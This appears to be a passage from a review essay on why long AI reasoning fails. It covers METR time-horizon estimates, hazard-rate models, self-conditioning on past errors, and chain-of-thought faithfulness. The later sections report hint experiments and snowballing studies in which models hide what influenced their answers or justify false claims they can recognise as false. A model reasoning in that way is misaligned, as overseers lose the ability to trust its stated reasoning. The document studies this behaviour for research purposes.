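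Their remedy shortens the chains in the training data and trains with coarsely rounded weights. It reduced the amplification factor by up to eightfold and improved accuracy by 3.5% on average across seven tasks, and by 8.2% on longer inputs. The approach suits numerical procedures better than names, because the analysis treats each output as a weighted average of possible tokens, whereas a model that writes "Pettifer" has named a different person.

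### METR's time horizons

Real work rarely divides into steps of equal difficulty, so METR, a research non-profit, measures a task's length by how long it takes people. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, skilled contractors first attempt the tasks, which come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. A task's length is the geometric mean of their successful times. The model then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve of success against the logarithm of length. The 50% horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%. It does not measure how long a model can work unattended, and models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

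These data can be used to test whether the error rate is constant. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, with the task's length measured by how long a human would take. The agent's success rate would then fall exponentially as tasks get longer. Doubling a task's length would square the success rate, and the 50% horizon would be the agent's half-life. For every model, the 50% horizon would be ln(0.5)/ln(0.8) ≈ 3.1 times the 80% horizon.

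| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant failure rate | any | any | 3.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 min | 15 min | 3.9 |
| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 25 min | 5.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 27 min | 10.7 |

Ord had the figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and considered their ratio of about 4 close enough to 3.1, given the noise. The ratio for GPT-5 is further from 3.1, using figures from METR that tdo (2025) relayed on a discussion forum in *tdko's Shortform*. The Opus 4.5 figures come from METR's first estimate for that model, in December 2025, before METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting. Those figures are hard to reconcile with a single half-life. On Ord's assumption, a model that succeeds half the time on tasks of almost five hours should succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about an hour and a half.

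A mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce such a gap even if every individual task has a constant failure rate. Suppose the model has a half-life of 20 hours on 60% of tasks and 30 minutes on the other 40%, whatever their length. Its average success rate on tasks of length t minutes is

S(t) = 0.6 × 2^(−t/1200) + 0.4 × 2^(−t/30)

The success rate falls to 80% at 28 minutes and to 50% at 5 hours 17 minutes, which is about 11 times as long. It drops quickly at first because the model fails the hard tasks, then slowly because nearly all the remaining successes are on easy ones. Ord already warned of this effect in a footnote to his 2025 paper.

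METR's tasks do seem to vary in how hard they are for a model. On those that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on about a third, and had varying results on the rest. If every attempt had been a fair coin flip, all six runs would have had the same result on only about 3% of these tasks.

### What became of the half-life

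Ord gave up the constant rate in February 2026. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepted a reanalysis that used a more flexible curve, the Weibull:

S(t) = exp(−(t/λ)^κ)

Here λ sets the time scale, and κ sets how the *hazard rate* changes with time. The hazard rate is the chance of failing in the next moment after surviving so far. It is constant when κ is 1 and falls over time when κ is lower. The estimates of κ for AI models clustered around 0.6, and the estimate for people was 0.37. Ord was puzzled that Opus 4.5 had a κ similar to other models, because an unusually low value would have explained its two horizons.

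The choice of curve matters little near the 50% point but a lot at high reliability. For a model with a 50% horizon of five hours, a constant failure rate gives a 99% horizon of about four minutes, while a Weibull curve with κ = 0.6 gives about 15 seconds. METR's curve fits slightly better than the Weibull and gives a 99% horizon about 20 times longer than the Weibull's. Ord concluded that such horizons are deeply uncertain. METR does not report them because measuring them would require many more very short tasks.

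But a falling curve across tasks does not show that the risk falls over the course of a single task. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that if the 50% horizon on METR's type of curve is at least four times the 80% horizon, some mixture of constant-rate tasks reproduces the curve exactly, and so does a mixture of tasks on which the risk rises with time. No amount of data on single runs can distinguish between the two mixtures.

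Repeated runs of the same task can help show whether the risk of failure changes as the task goes on. If the risk is constant, two runs of a task are as likely to both succeed as one run of a task of the same kind that is twice as long. This remains true after averaging over easy and hard tasks. In the mixture above, a single run succeeds on 80% of 28-minute tasks, and two runs both succeed on 69%, which is also the single-run rate at 56 minutes. The single task with the same success rate as two runs would be more than twice as long if risk fell during a task, and less than twice as long if it rose.

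Zhao applied this test to two releases of METR's data and found no clear evidence of falling risk in any model. In the older release, the five strongest models all showed evidence against falling risk, even when he compared only runs launched at different times. In the newer release, three of five did. But when he used only tasks with actual human timings, none of the ten strongest models showed evidence against falling risk. The test also assumes that the mix of difficulty is the same at every length and that a long task behaves like a short one continued, and these data can't confirm either assumption. An apparent rise in risk could come from compounding errors or from long tasks being harder for a model than their human times suggest.

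The time a task takes humans is an uneven measure of its difficulty for AI models. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, estimated how difficult METR's 228 tasks are for AI models and found that difficulty hardly changes as human time rises from 2 to 30 minutes. Progress from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon was therefore much easier than progress from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. For 29% of the tasks, the human time was an expert's figure and did not come from the usual human attempts.

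### Longer horizons, messier tasks

The measurements become less certain as the models improve. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports a 50% horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, explains that the test suite has few very long tasks and that the human completion times for those tasks are more often guesses. METR labels values above 16 hours on that suite unreliable.

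METR published its newest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news site The Information, reports that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a human about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. That is a press account of a new and longer set of tasks, so its figures may not be comparable with the older ones. Still, the trend is evidence against the claim that long reasoning must fail. If the failure rate is constant, the four-minute horizon that Nguyen and Fithian give for GPT-4 corresponds to a 16% chance of failure per minute of human working time, compared with 0.03% for a 40-hour horizon.

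The gains are weaker where success is a matter of judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the proposed evaluations useful. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, an essay from the same month, argues that METR's chart greatly overstates the length of the tasks AI can complete in real research.

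The essay draws on internal OpenAI figures from the company's *Research acceleration*. In October 2026 OpenAI estimated that its agents succeeded on 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and on 35% of those that would take four to eight. If the failure rate were constant, doubling the task length would have squared the success rate, reducing it to about 21%. Success also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing code for the systems that run finished models. Differences of that size could make success fall more slowly with length than a constant rate predicts, even if the risk of failure never falls within a single task.

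## Does one mistake make the next more likely?

In the Durham answer, the model only carried a mistake forward. The best evidence that mistakes can also cause new ones (self-conditioning) comes from experiments in which researchers put mistakes into a model's context and measure what it writes next.

### Exposure bias

During pretraining, a model predicts the eleventh token of a sentence from the first ten in the corpus, even if it gave the tenth a low probability. When it writes an answer, it predicts the eleventh token from text that includes whatever it sampled as the tenth. This mismatch is called *exposure bias*. The model learns from correct prefixes but then has to continue its own flawed ones. A low training loss is weak evidence that it can do this well, because the loss is an average over prefixes from the corpus.

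One mistake may also make the next more likely for a simpler reason. A page of arithmetic with six wrong sums probably contains a seventh, so a model that predicts the likeliest continuation of that page should predict another wrong sum. If this is what happens, improving a model's predictions would not make it less prone to these errors.

### Snowballing

*How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press et al., 2023) tested ChatGPT and GPT-4 on 1,500 yes/no questions that are hard to answer without working through steps: whether a number is prime, whether any US senator had represented a certain state and attended a certain college, and whether a list of flights connects two cities. Both models began more than 95% of their answers with "Yes" or "No". ChatGPT was wrong 60% of the time and GPT-4 83%, and both went on to justify their wrong answers. For example, GPT-4 answered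 that 9,677 is not prime and gave 13 × 745 as its factorization, but that product is 9,685.

The researchers then asked the same model about each false claim on its own in a new session, such as whether 9,677 is divisible by 13. Averaged over the three sets of questions, ChatGPT recognised 67% of its false claims as false and GPT-4 recognised 87%, so ignorance doesn't explain most of these claims. The evidence is weaker for the prime numbers and the flights, because the right verdict on those claims was always "No", and a model inclined to say "No" would score well without knowing anything. ChatGPT showed no such inclination on the primes, where it rejected only 37% of its false claims, but GPT-4 rejected 93%, which could reflect either knowledge or a tendency to say "No".

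When the researchers added "Let's think step by step" to the prompt, ChatGPT's error rate fell to 9% and GPT-4's to 4%. GPT-4 still got 58 questions wrong, and in 55 of those answers it made a claim that it rejected when asked about it separately.

The models tested are now outdated, and the experiment's design also has a limit. Once a model has denied that a prime number is prime, any factors it offers must be wrong. The experiment therefore shows that a false answer can lead a model to make the false claim needed to support it, but not that the model becomes less accurate at steps it could still get right.

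### A running sum

Sinha and colleagues designed a task to measure this. The prompt contains a dictionary that gives each of 100 common words a value between −99 and 99. At each turn the model receives a word, looks up its value and reports the new running total. If "alarm" is 88, "coach" is −31 and "doubt" is −64, the right totals are 88, 57 and −7. The task needs no outside knowledge, and the model doesn't have to plan because the words it receives determine each step. An earlier mistake does not count against later turns. If a model wrote 58 at the second turn and −6 at the third, the third step would still be correct, because 58 − 64 = −6.

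In the main test, seven Qwen3 and Gemma3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters had to give the running total without writing out any reasoning. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn. Even the best, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% task accuracy within 15 turns, so more than half of its runs contained a mistake by then. At a constant 99% accuracy per turn, that would have taken 69 turns. The models were nearly perfect at looking up words alone and at adding pairs of numbers alone, so the difficulty was in doing both while keeping a total up to date.

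Self-conditioning can't explain these first mistakes, but accuracy per turn also kept falling as the runs went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with artificial ones, made a chosen share of them wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Because they set the error rate themselves, differences in difficulty between runs can't explain the result.

Accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start even when every earlier answer in the history was correct, so length alone lowers accuracy to some extent. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers in the history rose. Over 100 turns, length had little effect on models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, which were almost perfect at turn 100 after a correct history. Errors in the history still lowered their accuracy, so greater size did not eliminate self-conditioning.

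A small calculation gives a sense of what this feedback can do. Suppose a model's error rate is e after a flawless history and rises by c times the share of earlier steps that were wrong. In the long run that share, f, settles where

f = e + cf, so f = e/(1 − c)

If e is 1%, a c of 0.5 doubles the long-run error rate to 2%, and a c of 0.9 raises it to 10%. In real models, the error rate need not rise linearly with past errors, but the formula shows why a modest dependence on them may hardly matter while a strong one ruins a long run.

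### Models that think first

Qwen3 models can also run in a thinking mode, in which they reason at length before each answer. In this mode, accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Prompting a model to reason is not enough to get this result, since Gemma3 models prompted to write a chain of thought were still affected by earlier errors. That test is harder to interpret, though, because the researchers also had to invent flawed reasoning for the earlier turns.

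The Qwen3 models' reasoning did not refer to their earlier answers. If the models ignored those totals, they presumably avoided the errors in them by adding up the words again from the beginning. This works only while the original inputs are still in the context and are few enough to go through again.

Sinha and colleagues also measured how many words a model could add up in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. Without written reasoning, none of the models they tried, including DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, got past six. The leading models of 2025 got much further with written reasoning. The last column gives the constant error rate per step that the horizon formula implies.

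| Model | Steps in one turn | Implied error rate per step |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 0.01% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 0.05% |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 0.06% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 0.19% |

The counts are approximate because cost limited the tests of such models to between 20 and 50 runs each. Addition is also a lenient test, since a model could in theory learn to add a whole list in parallel. When the researchers asked models to multiply 2 × 2 matrices instead, none could multiply even two without written reasoning.

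*Think Fast* (2026) found that the best models could reliably follow data through five or six hops without a chain of thought, which is close to the 2025 limit for sums. In *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, Pai and Xian (2026) had the open model gpt-oss-120b compute MD5, a function that scrambles a text into a 32-character code, through 196 tool calls. The model had to copy four large numbers correctly from each round to the next. On one provider's servers, 34 runs produced a code, and 21 of them (62%) got it exactly right. Another 71 runs there never produced one, though some of these were development runs that the researchers aborted. A fairly small model can therefore do long exact work, but 62% overstates how often it succeeds because that figure leaves out the runs that produced no code.

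### Errors that persist in real tasks

Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that success on a synthetic task is necessary but not sufficient for long real-world work. Real tasks offer many possible actions and often have more than one correct plan. Under their measure of task accuracy, a model also gets no credit for correcting a mistake. They present self-conditioning as a property of current models that further training might change.

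To check more realistic tasks, they read annotated failures from three agent tests. They judged that something like self-conditioning occurred in about 48% of failures in ALFWorld (household chores in a text world), 33% in WebShop (simulated online shopping) and 20% in GAIA (questions for a general assistant). In one WebShop run, the agent kept rewording its search and paging through irrelevant results. These percentages are weaker evidence than the running sum. The researchers call the judgement of each step subjective, and an agent may repeat a bad search because it can't produce a better one, whether or not its history contains errors.

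A mistake can also last for a whole run without making new mistakes more likely. Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, gave Qwen3-8B, with thinking off, a ledger task in which it numbered each record. Without interference, it made no numbering errors in 8,000 steps. When Serval added 10 to one number in the model's history, the numbers in all 20 runs were still exactly 10 too high 16 to 20 steps later. The model still added 1 correctly each time, so its step accuracy had not fallen even though every number after the change was wrong.

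Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, found similar persistence in 95 failed runs of systems with several agents. The error that led to failure typically entered 18% of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the run ended, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on the contradiction. Claude annotated the runs, with few human checks. None of the agents' attempted repairs removed the error, partly because the study included only failed runs, and a run with a successful repair would probably not have failed.

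In ordinary prose, false claims tend to follow one another. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, checked long factual answers claim by claim. For the smallest Qwen3 model he tested, with 0.6 billion parameters, a claim was 1.08 times as likely to be false after a false claim as after a true one. At 8 billion parameters, the ratio was 1.71. Part of this increase arises because the small model's claims were false 74% of the time even after a true one, so its ratio could not have exceeded 1.35. But the gap in percentage points also grew, from about 6 to about 21.

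On one benchmark in Chakrabarti's study, the 32-billion-parameter model's false-claim rate rose from about 11% at the start of an answer to 28% at the end, while the smallest model's rose from 63% to 72%. The larger model was far more accurate throughout, so Chakrabarti's conclusion that bigger models are less reliable is misleading. False claims may also cluster because some topics are harder than others, or because answers begin with the best-known facts. Chakrabarti tried to rule out such causes by changing how the models chose tokens after a false claim, which removed 35% to 74% of later false claims. But this method used a stronger model at every token, so some of the improvement may come from that model's knowledge.

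### One step at a time

If past errors cause harm through the context, an obvious remedy is to give the model a fresh context for every step. Pushkin and Abbé (2026) tested this in *LEAD* with Checkers Jumping, a puzzle in which n red and n blue pieces swap sides along a row with one empty cell. The solution takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves, or 195 for n = 13. The prompt explains the winning strategy, so the model only has to carry it out. In their *atomic decomposition*, each call gives the model the rules and the current position, and the model returns one move and the new position. It never sees its earlier moves or reasoning, so a past mistake can't serve as a bad example.

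A wrong position still affects later steps, because the next call starts from it as if it were correct. Pushkin and Abbé call this the *no-recovery bottleneck*. If the model fails at one step 90% of the time, it can solve the whole puzzle at most 10% of the time, however good it is at the other steps. Checkers Jumping has such steps, and on the hardest ones o4-mini usually left out a piece when copying a long block of identical red pieces. Voting among repeated attempts doesn't help when most of them contain the same error. In another puzzle, the Tower of Hanoi, errors were rare at every step, and one-step calls with voting worked well.

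Their alternative, LEAD, gives the model a little more context where it seems to need it:

1. The model proposes the next step several times from the current position. If all the proposals agree, the program accepts the step.
2. If they differ, the model writes out eight steps at a time, starting from the current position and from the one before it.
3. The program discards any sequence that contradicts the moves already made, and the remaining sequences vote on the next step until one option leads by three votes.

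A model can be more likely to get a hard step right if it starts a few moves earlier. On one 15-a-side puzzle, GPT-5.2 got the hardest step right in 50% of attempts that began at that step, 74% of those that began one move earlier, and all of those that began two moves earlier. The model's own recent output improved its accuracy here, whereas wrong totals in the running sum lowered accuracy.

At n = 12, o4-mini solved none of the puzzles with one-step calls, 16% with voting added and 56% with LEAD. At n = 13, it solved 76% with LEAD, using about 7 million tokens per solution, compared with 460,000 for one-step calls. At n = 17, GPT-5.2 solved 80% of the puzzles with LEAD, using 43.5 million tokens, over 70 times as many as with one-step calls. LEAD makes the program less likely to accept a wrong step, but it can't undo a step once the program has accepted it, because it discards every sequence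 that disagrees. It is most useful in tasks where a short description of the current position contains everything needed for the next step.

### Changing the context or the model

Keeping only the most recent turns is a less drastic change to the context. This helped Gemma3-12B with the running sum, where the last total and the next word are enough to continue. It also shortened the context, so removing errors may not be the only reason for the improvement. An even smaller change was enough in Serval's numbering task, where all 20 runs returned to the right number within two steps when an exact reminder of the last valid number preceded each message. But that reminder came from a program with access to the correct answer. In the running sum, asking the models to check their own totals gave mixed results.

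Deleting or adding text can also cause errors. When Pai and Xian removed gpt-oss-120b's earlier reasoning from its context, its success rate on MD5 fell sharply. Serval found that putting a block of irrelevant text before each message caused numbering errors in every run. Returning an agent to an earlier, error-free state is often not enough either. Wang and colleagues judged that this would have rescued 35 of their 95 failed runs, but that in 56 the agent would have followed the same faulty plan or policy again.

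The other approach is to train the model to cope with its own errors. Reinforcement learning addresses exposure bias directly, because the model trains on text it wrote itself, including its mistakes, and is rewarded for the final result. Ranzato and colleagues proposed it for this purpose in 2015. Zhang and colleagues suggested fine-tuning on examples in which a wrong solution is followed by an apology and a correct solution. Some evidence suggests that thinking models, which usually undergo a lot of reinforcement learning, recover better. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) found that thinking models recovered from detected failures two to three times as often as ordinary instruction-following models on tests that reward step-by-step computation, but less often on LogiQA2, a logic test.

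Sinha and colleagues suggest reinforcement learning as one possible reason the thinking models resisted self-conditioning. Another possible reason is that the software deletes the reasoning from earlier turns, which changes the context but not the model. Their results suggest that reinforcement learning alone was not enough, since the Qwen3 models did self-condition with thinking switched off. To measure its effect, researchers would have to compare a model before and after reinforcement learning, with the same errors in its history and the same amount of reasoning allowed.

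## Does the written reasoning show how the model reached its answer?

Errors compound only if later steps and the final answer depend on earlier steps. This is clearly the case in the running sum, since models without written reasoning could add only a few words in one turn. On easier questions, a model may settle on an answer before it writes anything and then write steps to justify it, which *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) calls *post-hoc reasoning*. The snowballing experiments contained obvious cases, because the models wrote "Yes" or "No" before explaining. When the explanation comes before the answer, we can't tell from the order of the text whether the explanation affected the answer.

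### Two definitions

Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026), in *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*, defined faithfulness in two ways, using a task small enough to check completely. They trained tiny transformers on chains such as

2 × 9 − 19 → 18 − 19 → 96

The arithmetic is modulo 97, so numbers wrap around after 96 and 18 − 19 gives 96 instead of −1. The model receives the first expression and writes the other two.

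Under a definition based on *consistency*, reasoning is faithful if the model writes the correct step and the correct answer for every question. This mostly tests correctness. The Pettifer chain would count as unfaithful, although the wrong name probably did lead the model to Durham. The definition would also count reasoning as faithful when the model works out 96 directly from the question and never uses the "18 − 19" it has written.

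The other definition is based on *intervention*. Suppose the researchers replace the 18 with 50. A model that uses the step now answers 50 − 19 = 31, while a model that uses only the question still answers 96. If A(x, s) is the model's answer given question x and written step s, the two extremes are

stepwise reasoning: A(x, s) = the value of s, whatever x is

skip-step reasoning: A(x, s) = the correct answer to x, whatever s is

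Under the definition, perfect faithfulness also requires every written step to be correct, so the Pettifer chain would fail that requirement too. But the stepwise condition alone separates whether a step was correct from whether the answer came from it.

Some papers use "faithful" to mean something closer to "valid". Lv, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Faithful Reasoning Processes with Spatio-Temporal Latent Dynamics for Large Language Models*, distinguish "causal" faithfulness from "observable" faithfulness. Reasoning is observably faithful if it is logically valid, grounded in evidence and consistent with the answer. Their training method targets this second kind, so a model that scores well on it might still not use its written steps to reach its answer.

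In the arithmetic task, the models' behaviour depended on errors in the training data. The researchers corrupted a number in some of the questions and in some of the written steps, but not in the final answers. When few steps were wrong, the models learned to reason step by step. Above a certain error rate, they learned to skip the step because the question predicted the answer more reliably. During training with 1% of questions and 10% of steps corrupted, a model first used the step, then for a while guessed almost at random whenever the step contradicted the question, and finally ignored the step.

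These transformers had three layers and learned only by predicting the next token, so the thresholds are not evidence about a commercial model trained with reinforcement learning. The experiment does show that unfaithful reasoning can arise from ordinary training, without any reward for concealment.

### Cutting, corrupting and rewording the chain

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, applied interventions to a real assistant, a model with 175 billion parameters built by Anthropic. They collected 100 chains of thought for each question in eight multiple-choice tests, with an average length of four sentences, and altered them in four ways:

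1. They cut the chain after each sentence and asked for the answer at once. If the model already gave its eventual answer, the remaining sentences had not changed it.
2. They had a model put a mistake into one sentence, then let the assistant write the rest of the chain and answer.
3. They had a model paraphrase the beginning of the chain without seeing the question. A fall in accuracy would suggest that the exact wording carried information hidden from human readers.
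4. They replaced the chain with rows of dots. If accuracy stayed high, the benefit would come from the extra computation that more tokens allow and not from the reasoning.

In one question, 30% of "Huhulians" own a television and 24% of those owners have at least four. The assistant had to work out what share of all Huhulians own at least four, and its original reasoning gave the right answer, 7.2%. After the researchers changed the 24% to 20% in that reasoning, the assistant calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%, so it was clearly using the text.

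The table gives results for four of the eight tests. The last two columns show how often the answer changed, from 0 (never) to 1 (always), averaged over the positions of the cut or the mistake.

| Test | Accuracy without chain | Accuracy with chain | Change after cutting | Change after mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 28% | 43% | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 42% | 43% | 0.26 | 0.31 |
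| HellaSwag (completing a text) | 71% | 66% | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 96% | 96% | 0.02 | 0.07 |

On ARC Easy, the chain of reasoning was almost entirely unnecessary. The assistant relied on its chain more on LogiQA than on any other test except AQuA, yet gained only one percentage point in accuracy from it, and on HellaSwag the chain made it less accurate. A model can therefore use its reasoning without becoming much more accurate. Adding dots instead of a chain did not improve accuracy on any test, and paraphrasing the chain hardly changed it, so where the chain did help, the improvement came from its content.

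When researchers insert a mistake into a model's written reasoning, an unchanged answer is harder to interpret than a changed one. The model may have ignored the mistake, or it may have noticed it and corrected it in later sentences. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) removes this ambiguity by deleting everything after the step that contains the mistake. Lanham and colleagues note that even post-hoc reasoning may be an accurate account, since the written steps could match those the model has already carried out internally.

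Developers can also make a model depend more on its written reasoning. When researchers corrupted that reasoning in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023), models that broke a question into subquestions changed their answers much more often than models that wrote an ordinary chain of thought.

### Planted hints

The interventions above test whether the written reasoning influences the answer, while hint experiments test whether something outside that reasoning does. Researchers ask a model the same question with and without a hint that points to a wrong option. They keep the cases in which the model switches to the hinted option and check whether its reasoning mentions the hint.

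Turpin and colleagues introduced the method in 2023, giving models cues such as an expert's supposed opinion or worked examples in which the answer was always in the same position. The cues systematically changed the models' answers, but the models' explanations did not mention the cues. In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic extended the method to models trained to reason at length, using six kinds of hint. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so the omissions were not simply due to a lack of length.

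Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, repeated the experiment with 12 open models from nine families, 498 questions and versions of the same six hints. In 10,276 runs, a text hint moved the model to the hinted answer. Claude Sonnet 4 judged that the model acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these runs. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale and depended little on model size. Young also classified every case by a different method, which searched for telltale phrases and passed unclear cases to a panel of three other models.

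| Hint | Cases | Acknowledged, by Claude's judgement | Acknowledged, by phrases and panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own supposed earlier answer | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor's opinion | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| An answer key in the question's metadata | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The answer the grading program expects | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| A stolen answer key | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

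The hint that gives a professor's opinion ranks first by the phrase search and second to last by Claude's judgement. The phrase search accepts any statement like "the professor believes", whereas Claude had to decide whether the reasoning depended on the hint. A model that mentions the professor but claims to have reached the same view independently could therefore pass the search and fail with Claude. OLMo-3.1-32B-Think ranks third by Claude's judgement and ninth by the phrase search, although Young considers the ranking of the models stable across the two methods.

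Results differ as much between experiments as between judges. DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 74.8% of hints here, against 39% in the study by Chen and colleagues. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement. In some cases, the hint may also not have caused the change in answer. An unsure model might change its answer merely because the prompt is different, and about one in three such changes would land on the hinted option by chance. These rates are therefore good evidence that models often leave out what influenced them, but they don't measure how often any given model does so.

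A user who sees only the final response learns even less. By a crude keyword count, the models mentioned the hint in about 87.5% of their reasoning traces but only 28.6% of their final responses. GPT-OSS-120B mentioned it in 93% of traces and no final responses. Young calls this suppression, although a short response leaves out most of a long trace anyway.

### What an omitted hint does and doesn't prove

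A model can omit a hint from its written reasoning and still use every step it writes. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue that hint experiments count incomplete explanations as unfaithful. They reproduced the usual result with three small Llama and Gemma models, which omitted the hint in at least 80% of cases, then ran other tests on the chains that had omitted it. Replacing the whole chain with three dots changed the answer in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in 60% for one model with one kind of hint.

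Their most informative test swaps chains between questions. Let p(x, c) be the probability the model gives to the hinted option after question x and chain c. The plain question is x and the hinted one x_h. The model wrote c without the hint and c_h with it, but c_h does not mention the hint. Averaged over the questions,

direct effect = p(x_h, c) − p(x, c)

indirect effect = p(x, c_h) − p(x, c)

The indirect effect measures how much the chain changes the answer when the hint itself is absent. If the model chose its answer from the hint alone, this effect would be zero. With a professor's opinion as the hint, it was clearly different from zero for all three models on all three sets of questions, and often about as large as the direct effect.

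In the Leeds novelist example, the user's remark would have led the model to write that Oakes studied in Leeds, and that sentence would then have helped produce the answer. The objection is valid to the extent that leaving out the hint doesn't prove the model didn't use its stated steps. But the chain still misleads the reader, because it doesn't show that a different remark would have produced a different sentence about Oakes.

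Another of their arguments is weaker. They sampled many chains for each question and found that, for one Gemma model, the chance that at least one of 16 chains mentioned the professor was close to 90%. But a model that mentions him in only 13% of its chains would reach 89%, and a user normally reads one chain. Zaman and Srivastava reply that the chance barely rose with more samples for the less conspicuous hints. They think this suggests that the kind of hint decides whether a model can report it at all. They also acknowledge that the model they used to detect mentions had a precision of only 36% and a recall of 31%, but their results held when they kept only chains that contained none of the hint's words.

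### Which steps matter

In *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (September 2026), Du, Hoyle and colleagues measured the importance of single steps without inserting anything into the reasoning. They stopped a chain after each step, had the model continue 50 times from there, and measured what share of the continuations reached the original final answer. A step's importance is the change in that share from before the step to after it. They called a step consequential if they were 95% sure that the change exceeded ten percentage points.

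In one geometry problem, the model twice wrote, in similar words, that it might have made a mistake. One of these steps changed nothing, but the other led the model to find a sign error in a point's coordinates and raised the share from about 52% to about 94%.

The main data come from three Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters and thinking switched off, which each answered 180 mathematics problems ten times. For the smallest model only about 2% of steps were consequential, and with thinking switched on the figure was lower still. The researchers then asked other models to pick out the consequential steps by reading the text. The best of these judges did better than chance but scored only about a ninth of what the noise in the measurements would have allowed. Models fine-tuned for the job did better on chains that ended in a wrong answer. Of the 0.5% of steps they ranked highest,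 55% to 60% really were consequential, compared with 8% to 16% in chains that ended correctly. (These figures are for new responses to the kinds of problem used in training.)

A step with no measured importance can still be necessary. If a model works out a subtotal correctly in every continuation, writing it down doesn't change the odds of a correct answer, even though the answer depends on it. Du and colleagues make this point, but they sometimes conclude too much. With thinking switched on, the share of responses that were likely to end correctly from the first step rose from 24% to 61%, which they take to mean that more problems are "effectively solved before the response begins". But the continuations they counted include all the reasoning still to come, so the result is equally compatible with a model that reliably solves the problem as it writes.

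They also combined their measure with a planted cue, using 100 moral dilemmas and the smallest model with thinking switched on. The share of responses with at least one consequential step fell from 58% without the cue to 15% with it, and the model agreed with the cue 95% of the time. Some responses mentioned the cue even though none of their steps moved the answer, and these would have passed a hint experiment.

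Judges that read only the text also do poorly at classifying whole chains. In *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026), a language model that sorted chains into faithful and unfaithful averaged 57.5% accuracy over five datasets in the tests with Qwen3, compared with 50% for guessing. A classifier with access to the model's internal states reached 74.9%.

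### When the model needs its reasoning

Emmons and colleagues (2025) and METR (2025) are more hopeful. As Du and colleagues summarise their view, reasoning tends to be faithful if the model needs it to perform well. A hint removes that need because the model can copy the hinted answer. Low rates of acknowledgement in hint experiments therefore don't show that the written steps have no effect on the answer when a model solves a hard problem without a hint.

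Other results are consistent with this. Lanham and colleagues compared the answers that models of different sizes gave with and without a chain of thought. On seven of the eight tests, a model with 13 billion parameters changed its answer more often than the one with 175 billion. When adding 2 to 16 numbers, models depended more on the chain for harder sums, and larger models depended on it less. In the Qwen3 experiments, responses to difficult competition problems almost always contained a consequential step, while responses to easy school problems did less often.

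Whether a model needs to write out its reasoning depends on both the model and the task, so it changes as models improve. *Think Fast* found that the best models can now follow data through several hops without a chain of thought, so they may not need to write down the author of *The Ferry at Low Water* to answer a question about her university. Even when a model needs a chain of thought, some sentences in it may have no effect on the answer.

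### False steps that do no harm

If the answer doesn't depend on a written step, an error in that step can't make the answer wrong. Judging the steps by the final answers can therefore make them look more accurate than they are. Suppose a model writes 20 steps and gets each one right 95% of the time. If every answer depended on all 20, and no error were repaired or cancelled out, 36% of the answers would be right. Now suppose that on half the questions the model ignores its steps and answers from the question alone, with 80% accuracy. Then 58% of the answers are right (0.5 × 0.36 + 0.5 × 0.80). Someone who assumed that every step mattered would calculate an error rate of 2.7% per step, about half the true figure. That estimate would predict too many right answers on harder questions where the model has to use its steps.

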